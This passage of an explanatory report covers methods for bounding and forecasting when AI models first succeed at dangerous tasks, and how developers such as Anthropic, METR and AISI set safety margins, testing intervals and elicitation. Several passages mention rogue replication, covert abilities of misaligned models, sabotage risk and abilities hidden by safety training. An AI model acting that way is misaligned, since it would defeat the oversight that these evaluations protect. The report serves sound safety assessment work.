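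The bound applies only to the tested model under the tested conditions. To extend it to a larger model, the forecaster has to assume a slope, which is the amount the logit of the success rate rises with each tenfold increase in compute. The 1.49% bound is −4.19 on the logit scale. For a model with ten times the compute, a slope of 1 raises the bound to −3.19, a success rate of 3.9%, and a slope of 5 raises it to 0.81, or 69%. These bounds keep their 95% confidence only if the true slope is no steeper than the assumed one.

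Testers can offset the effect of the slope by making more attempts. To keep the larger model's bound at 1.5%, they would have to multiply the number of attempts on the smaller model by e^s, where s is the slope. That means about 540 attempts for a slope of 1 and 30,000 for a slope of 5.

### Why the bootstrap gives narrow intervals

Forecasters often estimate the uncertainty of a fitted curve with the *bootstrap*. They draw a new data set at random from the original one, with replacement, so that some results appear more than once and others not at all. They refit the curve, record its forecast and repeat the whole process hundreds of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the forecasts.

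Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, use 200 such refits to compare formulas for a model's loss, but they warn against using the spread of the refits as a prediction interval. The spread measures how much the fitted curve varies between refits and leaves out how far a new result may fall from the curve. It also shrinks as the number of training runs grows, even if the formula is wrong.

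For example, they trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and tried to predict the loss of the runs that used the most compute from runs that used less. The standard formula, which has the same form as the loss step of Bhagia and colleagues, was typically off by a factor of about 1.4. On a logarithmic scale its error was 0.331, and in 95% of the refits the error was between 0.328 and 0.334. A forecaster who looked only at how little the results varied between refits would have trusted the formula despite its large error.

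Software problems can narrow the interval further. *Ambiguous Fits* recounts that in 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the data behind DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law and found the original intervals implausibly narrow. The fitting software had stopped too early during the bootstrap.

When every attempt has failed, the bootstrap interval has no width. Any sample drawn from 200 failures contains only failures, so every refit gives the same curve, even though the exact upper bound on the success rate is 1.5%. With one success among the 200 attempts, the bootstrap interval has some width but is still too narrow. Its 95% range for the success rate is 0% to 1.5%, while the exact interval extends to 2.8%.

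### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* sets the width of an interval from the errors of past forecasts. If 90% of earlier forecasts were within 3% of the result, the next forecast gets a margin of 3% on either side. This works if the next error comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability.

Bryant and Liu collect past errors from forecasts that extrapolate in the same direction as the one they want to make, so that the errors are comparable. They sort the training runs by compute, fit their formula to the lowest 40% and predict the loss of all the others. They then move the cut up by five percentage points and repeat, stopping once it passes 85%. For a 90% interval, they discard the most extreme 5% of the errors at each end. Suppose the formula predicts a loss of 2.50 and the remaining errors range from 2% too low to 4% too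 high. The interval then runs from about 2.40 to 2.55, extending further below the prediction because the largest remaining errors were overestimates.

Unlike the bootstrap, this method can allow for a wrong curve if the curve has already caused errors. In one test, Bryant and Liu predicted seven large runs that used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the runs in the fit. The standard formula's forecasts were too high, and its intervals were wider than those of two better formulas. The stated 90% is approximate because the same run appears in several cuts, so its errors are not independent.

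Bryant and Liu predict only loss and explicitly exclude benchmark scores and emergent abilities, so none of their tests began where every model scores zero on a benchmark. The method has a serious weakness there, because a forecast of zero is always right while all models fail, and the past errors are therefore all zero.

If 60 models, in order of compute, all score zero and all had forecasts of zero, the 90% interval for the next model runs from 0% to 0%. If that model scores 20%, the interval misses it, and the method then discards the miss as an extreme error. With this many models, the interval keeps its zero width until the forecasts have missed three times. Yet a zero-width interval would have contained 60 of the first 61 results, or 98%, which is above the 90% target.

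The method also needs at least 19 past errors to give a 90% interval of this kind, but ProgramBench had results for only nine models when it came out.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos use conformal prediction to put 90% intervals on a finished model's missing benchmark scores. They estimate each prediction's reliability partly from how much several prediction methods disagree. This disagreement would be little help when the scores are mostly zeros, because the methods could all predict zero.

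### Intervals from many models and many curves

Three other methods base their predictions on patterns in a large collection of models or curves. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* estimates several hidden skills for each model family and constructs prediction intervals by simulation. The researchers repeatedly draw plausible values for the curve's parameters and the family's skills, then draw a score from the distribution given those values. The interval covers the middle 95% of the simulated scores.

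They fitted the framework to 285 models on 12 benchmarks. To test it, they withheld models such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B but kept smaller models from the same families. Nearly all the intervals contained the true score. Most were narrow, but those for GPQA and MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, were wide because scores on these benchmarks do not rise cleanly with model size. Most of the width came from the scatter of scores around the fitted curve, and little came from uncertainty in the curve's parameters.

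These tests did not begin at the floor, because the fit included models from other families that already scored above it. On an open-ended task that every model fails, the framework would have two problems. It describes scores with a beta distribution, whose formula contains the logarithm of the score, so a score of exactly zero needs some adjustment first. The assumed scatter also shrinks as the predicted score μ approaches zero:

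variance = μ(1 − μ) / (1 + φ)

Here φ is a constant for each benchmark. If φ is 50, the standard deviation is 7 percentage points for a predicted score of 50%, but only 0.4 points for a predicted score of 0.1%. If the curve wrongly predicts a score near zero, the scatter term barely widens the interval.

Bayesian methods begin with a prior, a distribution over possible curves, and give more weight to the curves that match the data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to do this in one step. The network is given part of each of many artificial scaling curves, generated from a prior, and learns to predict a distribution for the rest. The curves show error or loss, so lower is better. Some fall without a break, some fall with one to three breaks, and some fall, rise and fall again, so the prediction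 intervals can allow for several shapes.

Lee and colleagues point out that a flat stretch can mean either that improvement has ended or that it has not yet begun. Some of their artificial curves start on a plateau, and for curves without breaks they let the network's input end at any point. Training therefore included some forecasts made from the initial plateau, although only on artificial curves. When the input contains only a plateau, the predicted date of improvement depends mostly on the prior.

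For falling curves with breaks, they always showed the network everything up to the last break. They thought later breaks were too unpredictable, since "almost anything could happen", and expected that including them would make the intervals too wide and the forecasts worse. This is sensible if the goal is good average forecasts, but it trains the network not to expect another break, which may be the event that matters when forecasting a first success.

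In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a network instead on real results from 144 public training runs and 66 tasks. The network takes a model's accuracy so far and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens in a sample of text, and predicts five percentiles of the model's later accuracy. To train it to predict the 90th percentile, they penalise a forecast that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount.

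In the tests, 77.6% of results fell between the predicted 10th and 90th percentiles, close to the intended 80%. The tests included model families and a type of architecture that were not in the network's training data. The median forecast missed by an average of 2.0 percentage points.

Every forecast began after the first 20% of a training run and covered the rest of the same run, so the network always had the model's early scores on the task as input. Some runs may still have been at chance by then, but the overall figure doesn't show how well the intervals worked for those runs. Of 1,000 results, for example, the intervals could contain 771 of 950 ordinary ones and only 5 of 50 lift-offs, and overall coverage would still be 77.6%.

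Snell and colleagues estimated ranges for the lift-off point from models that had scored at the floor, but only after fine-tuning had raised those models' scores above it.

### Taking bounds over every curve that fits

*Ambiguous Fits* examines how much forecasts can differ when curves of the same form fit the data almost equally well. On an artificial ladder, Bruno Mlodozeniec and Spencer Frei found two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the lowest possible. They extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, where the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

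On four real ladders, including those for Llama 3 and Delphi, curves that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's choice gave estimates of the required compute that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this disagreement arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. Its fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum, so the comparison included some curves that fitted clearly better than its choice and many that fitted slightly worse than the best one.

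Mlodozeniec and Frei calculate the highest and lowest forecasts among all the curves that fit nearly as well as the best one, rather than reporting a single curve. Their algorithm divides the possible parameter values into boxes. For each box, it calculates a limit on how well any curve with parameters in that box could fit, and discards the box if a fit at that limit would still be too poor. It divides the remaining boxes further until it can guarantee bounds on the forecast.

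For curves with three parameters, each bound took less than a minute to compute. For the five-parameter formulas common in ladder forecasts, guaranteed bounds at the required precision needed more computation than they had available, so they searched for the extreme curves without a guarantee of finding them. The true ranges for the four real ladders are therefore at least as wide as the ranges they found.

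These bounds account for parameter uncertainty more thoroughly than a bootstrap does, but only within the chosen formula. They have no probability attached, and they leave out random variation between training runs. All the ladders measure loss, so none of these tests began at a benchmark's floor.

A forecaster could compute the same kind of bounds over success curves. In the earlier three-slope example, the range for the next model would run from almost 0% to almost 100%. Setting a maximum slope narrows the range enough to be useful. If the forecaster can rule out slopes above 2, then 200 failures imply a success rate of at most 10% for a model with ten times the compute.

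The methods differ most in how they treat a wrong curve or a new training recipe:

| Method | Few attempts | Uncertain parameters | Wrong curve | New training recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact upper bound | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bootstrap | Only with some successes | Only with some successes | No | No |
| Conformal prediction | If past errors reflect it | If past errors reflect it | If past errors reflect it | If past errors reflect it |
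| Latent variable framework | As scatter in the scores | Yes | No | Only differences like those between known families |
| Network trained on artificial curves | As noise | Yes | Only shapes in the prior | No |
| Network trained on real runs | If past runs reflect it | If past runs reflect it | If past runs reflect it | If past runs reflect it |
| Bounds over all good fits | No | Yes | No | No |

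### One-sided bounds and a prior on the slope

A developer who claims that the next model will still fail is wrong only if the model's success rate is higher than claimed. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. After 200 attempts with no successes, the lower end is zero anyway, and the upper end is 1.8%. A one-sided 95% bound puts the whole 5% at the upper end, which lowers it to 1.5%.

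To extend this bound to a larger model, the forecaster could estimate the slope from similar tasks that models have already begun to solve. The curves that Ruan and colleagues fitted for Llama 2 models imply slopes of about 2.2 for two-digit multiplication, 2.3 for questions in Persian and 5.5 for three-digit subtraction. Starting from the 1.5% bound, ten times the compute gives an upper bound of 12% with a slope of 2.2 and 79% with a slope of 5.5. Three tasks are too few to settle which slope to use, and even two arithmetic tasks can have very different slopes.

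With results from many similar tasks, the forecaster could choose a slope that only 2.5% of them exceed. After 200 failures, the 97.5% upper bound on the tested model's success rate is 1.8%. The chance that either limit is wrong is at most 5%. If the chosen slope is 3, the upper bound for a model with ten times the compute is 27%, compared with 100% if the slope had no limit.

This prior can easily be too optimistic about safety. Slopes from whole benchmarks are usually too shallow for single tasks. If models start solving half of a benchmark's tasks at 10^22 FLOP and the other half at 10^24, the average rises gradually even though success on each task jumps. The prior also leaves out tasks that no model has solved, since nobody can measure their slopes. And it assumes that the next model uses a similar training recipe. If a new recipe helps as much as another tenfold increase in compute,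 the 12% bound in the multiplication example rises to 56%.

A forecaster can also apply conformal prediction across tasks instead of across models, which avoids choosing a curve or a slope. The forecaster lists 99 similar tasks that every model of an earlier generation failed, and records how the next generation scored on each, including any zeros. If today's task is comparable to those 99, and the coming step between generations is comparable to the earlier one, the fifth-highest score is a 95% upper bound. But all 99 scores come from the same step, so they show how much results vary between tasks and almost nothing about how much they vary between steps. A forecaster would need results from many generations of models to estimate the probability of an unusually large improvement in training.

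## Safety margins for the claim that a model will still fail

An upper bound on the next model's success rate supports a safety claim only if it is below the dangerous level. The *safety margin* is the gap a developer requires between a forecast and that level before treating a model as still unable to do the task. For example, if a forecaster expects the first success at 30 times the compute of today's best model, a cautious developer might protect any model within a factor of ten of that compute as if it could already do the task.

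### The premises of the claim

The claim that the next model will still fail depends on four premises: the models tested so far have failed, the testers made a fair attempt to get them to succeed, the next model will be better by no more than a known amount, and an improvement of that size will not be enough for it to succeed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required evidence on much the same points before the company could treat a model as safely below a danger threshold. It also required a convincing case that the company was testing for the most likely threats, because a model can fail an irrelevant test and still be dangerous.

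Failures may come from the test instead of the model. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Removing seven faulty tasks raised this to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR addressed the problem by inspecting the failed runs, repeating the calculation and showing that its conclusion still held.

Whether the attempt was fair depends on who might misuse the model, since an attacker may have more money or skill than the testers. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study of seven models on two simulated attacks, found that performance did not plateau as the models used more computing power per attempt. Testers can still match the resources of a realistic attacker. In 2025 Anthropic required tests on models without the safety training that could hide an ability, and allowed for fine-tuning and expert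 prompting. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step.

A limit on the next model's improvement is harder to defend. Developers choose how much compute to use, but they don't know in advance how much a new training recipe will help. Performance can also change between checkpoints of the same model. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. The difference could be luck, but the new checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

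Developers can limit *effective compute*, which counts better training methods as extra compute. But this measure summarises performance across many tests, so one dangerous ability can improve faster than developers would expect from it.

The remaining premise is that success won't begin within the limit. Even a fourfold increase in effective compute can raise a 1% success rate to 27% if the slope is 6 logits per tenfold increase. The usual defense of the premise is that abilities have improved fairly smoothly so far, which METR has found for agents and Anthropic relied on in 2024. But this is an observation about past models, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation. A sudden gain could undermine that report's structured argument, or *safety case*, about misaligned models, because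 one of its claims is that the models probably lack strong covert abilities.

### Forms a margin can take

One way to add a safety margin is to set an alarm on easier tasks. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) gave five example tasks that were simpler than surviving and replicating without human help. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks would set off the alarm. A model with a 10% chance of success on every attempt would set off the alarm about 77% of the time, and one with a 5% chance would do so 32% of the time. The alarm can therefore catch a model that usually fails, but its value depends on how far ahead of the dangerous ability the easier ones appear.

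A developer can also limit how much a model improves between tests. In 2023 Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed to set the alarm at one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model passes one test just below the alarm level and has almost four times as much effective compute by the next. Its effective compute would then still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level. This works only if the developer knows the danger level.

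Extra elicitation gives a third kind of margin, by making today's model perform like a stronger one. If a model still fails after fine-tuning, a slightly stronger model without fine-tuning will probably fail too. Anthropic's 2023 definition of a dangerous model included any model that could gain a dangerous ability through further training and other improvements costing less than 1% of the original training. Testers who want a margin should give the model generous resources, even if this makes trends harder to measure. When AISI estimates time horizons, it instead limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do.

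An evaluator can calculate an upper bound on the capabilities of future models and require it to stay below a danger level. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

### Turning a forecast into months of warning

Suppose a forecaster expects lift-off at 30 times the effective compute of the best tested model, but similar forecasts have missed by up to a factor of five. Lift-off could then come at only 6 times today's effective compute. To convert this into time, the forecaster has to assume a growth rate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year, because compute and training efficiency each triple. If progress ran twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold. These are illustrations, not measurements. The number of months until lift-off is

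12 × ln(multiple of today's effective compute) / ln(yearly growth)

For a multiple of 6 and ninefold growth, this gives 12 × 1.79 / 2.20, or 9.8 months. Other errors give:

| Possible error in the forecast | Earliest lift-off | Warning at 9× a year | Warning at 81× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30× | 18.6 months | 9.3 months |
| Factor of 2 | 15× | 14.8 months | 7.4 months |
| Factor of 5 | 6× | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
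| Factor of 10 | 3× | 6.0 months | 3.0 months |

If testing takes one month and building new safeguards takes six, a forecast that is off by as much as a factor of five leaves almost three months to spare at the slower growth rate. At the faster rate, the same error would make the safeguards two months late. An error of a factor of ten would make them a month late even at the slower rate.

The assumed factor of five may be too optimistic. Fine-tuning forecasts have extended only to about four times the compute, which is less than eight months of growth at the slower rate, so we can't use their past errors to estimate how far off a 30-fold forecast would be. A model can also become dangerous before lift-off if an attacker can make thousands of attempts.

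### What developers have committed to

Anthropic's policies show how a company replaced fixed margins with judgement:

| Version | When to test or report | Buffer | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Every 4× in effective compute and every 3 months | 6× | Up to 1% of training cost |
| May 2025 | After 4× in effective compute or 6 months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation | No fixed figure | Match realistic attackers |
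| July 2026 | Risk report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for much more capable models | No fixed figure | No fixed amount |

The company dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. By then it had also admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't confidently predict one. It considered the risk minimal while abilities improved smoothly, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

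Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three to six months because the three-month interval had led to rushed work. The fourfold trigger remained in the May 2025 policy but does not appear in the July 2026 one, which Anthropic still listed as current in December. The company now publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

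Without a compute trigger, a fixed interval between tests gives less protection as progress speeds up. In six months, effective compute increases threefold if it grows ninefold a year, but ninefold if it grows 81-fold a year. At the faster rate, a trigger set at fourfold growth would require a new test after less than four months.

The 2026 policy also changed what happens when safeguards are not ready. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it couldn't protect a model adequately before reaching the next danger level. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

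Google DeepMind (2024) also planned a margin when it introduced its first framework, promising to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical threshold. In April 2026, the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas, according to an update to an earlier announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers them an improvement but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

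OpenAI (2023) included forecasting in its first Preparedness Framework, along with tracking and evaluating dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three categories of capability, one of which is biological and chemical. OpenAI (2026) says that this framework remains the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

### Claims about models that did not exist yet

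METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 also covered the model's possible successors. METR concluded that further incremental development was unlikely to lead to AI that greatly accelerated AI research, or to "rogue replication", in which AI systems obtain and keep the resources to operate without humans. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR called the evaluation a big step forward, but warned that extending the approach to rapidly improving models would take considerable work.

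METR calculated an explicit safety margin for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It used a bootstrap to estimate the model's current time horizon and the past rate of growth, then extended the trend about six months. It started the trend before the model's release date, in case OpenAI had already been using similar models internally. The 97.5th percentile of the resulting forecasts for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, which it still considered too low for either danger it was assessing.

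The measured horizon would have to double about 2.9 times to reach 20 hours. At the faster of two past rates that METR considered, one doubling every four months, this would take almost a year. But reaching 20 hours from the upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes would take only about ten weeks. METR's second reason for confidence was that agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on its tests.

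The forecast assumed that the trend would continue, and METR said it could not rule out a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute. The forecast also relied on OpenAI's assurances about training and elicitation, which METR had not independently verified. METR's tests may also not have been able to confirm a 20-hour horizon, because even a hypothetical agent that matched the best result on every task would have had a measured horizon of only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks.

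The forecast's 20-hour limit applies to an average horizon, so it doesn't rule out success on longer projects. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) found that agents inside AI companies were completing some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. This does not show that the forecast was wrong, because METR was not measuring the same average across tasks and the agents came from several companies. The agents were still much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating opponents, all of which matter for rogue replication.

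A safety margin based on a trend can shrink quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated from its cyberattack tests that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. If a danger level is three doublings away, models would reach it in two years at the first rate and in 14 months at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

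The February estimate had looked stable because leaving out any one model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This showed that the estimate did not depend on a single past result, but not how the next models would perform. AISI stresses that its fitted curve is not a prediction. AISI's longest test task takes an expert 12 hours, and both new models succeeded on nearly all the longest tasks, so AISI could not tell how much longer a task would have to be before the models began to fail.

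### How the costs of the two errors change the margin

A missed success means treating a dangerous model as safe. A false alarm means delaying or restricting a model that could not have done the harm. If p is the probability that the model can succeed, M is the cost of a miss and F is the cost of a false alarm, raising the alarm is cheaper on average when

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed success and a false alarm are equally harmful, the developer should raise the alarm when the model is more likely than not to succeed. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, a 1% chance of success is enough.

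This probability determines how far below the forecast lift-off point a model must stay. Suppose forecast errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of 3, and that a model becomes dangerous at lift-off. With ninefold yearly growth, the required margins are:

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Largest acceptable chance of success | Margin in effective compute | Equivalent time |
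|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | None | None |
| 10 times | 9% | 4.3× | 8 months |
| 100 times | 1% | 13× | 14 months |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 30× | 19 months |

The larger margins depend on how often very rare errors occur, and no one has enough past forecasts to measure that. If large errors are more common than the normal distribution implies, the margin can be much larger. With a cost ratio of 100, switching to a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same scale raises the margin from 13-fold to about 150-fold. A developer that accepts this distribution would have to treat almost any model it could build in the next two years as dangerous.

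Anthropic's 2023 rules treated the two errors very differently. After a false alarm, the company would pause training, investigate and design a better test. If a model had already passed the danger level, the company would immediately restrict access to the model's weights and consider deleting them.

False alarms can also do harm beyond delaying a product. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. If that is right, false alarms are more harmful relative to missed capabilities than a comparison between lost revenue and a catastrophe suggests. But the argument applies mainly to pausing, and much less to running another test or strengthening security early.

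### Whether a forecast can replace a test

One view is that forecasts should lead to more testing but never replace it. A test might show that a forecast of failure is wrong, and forecasters need the result to improve their next forecast. Anthropic's early policies gave forecasts a limited role. In 2023 it planned internal forecasts before each training run, including the chance of reaching the next danger level, but only to inform its leaders. In 2025 it called its forecasts informal and hoped to improve them until they could support decisions about risk. Many forecasts of 2026 underestimated how fast models would improve, which is another reason not to rely on a prediction of continued failure.

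The opposing view is that testing alone comes too late. A model must exist before it can be tested thoroughly, and if it succeeds, the developer needs time to build safeguards. Someone could also steal the model before testing is complete. Zinner (2026) similarly argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that benchmark results show an acceleration in AI progress only after the research behind it has happened.

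In November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its danger threshold for automated AI research. It based this on its forecast for future models and its overall rate of progress. This part of the threshold concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic has not published enough of the evidence. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic expects to cause the acceleration, or when.

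A forecast that a model may succeed can justify stronger protection before any test confirms it, but a developer should still test a model that it expects to fail. Anthropic applied a similar rule to test results in its 2025 policy. If the company could not show that a model was sufficiently below a threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it. Showing this becomes harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for automated research, but said that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and subjective. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.
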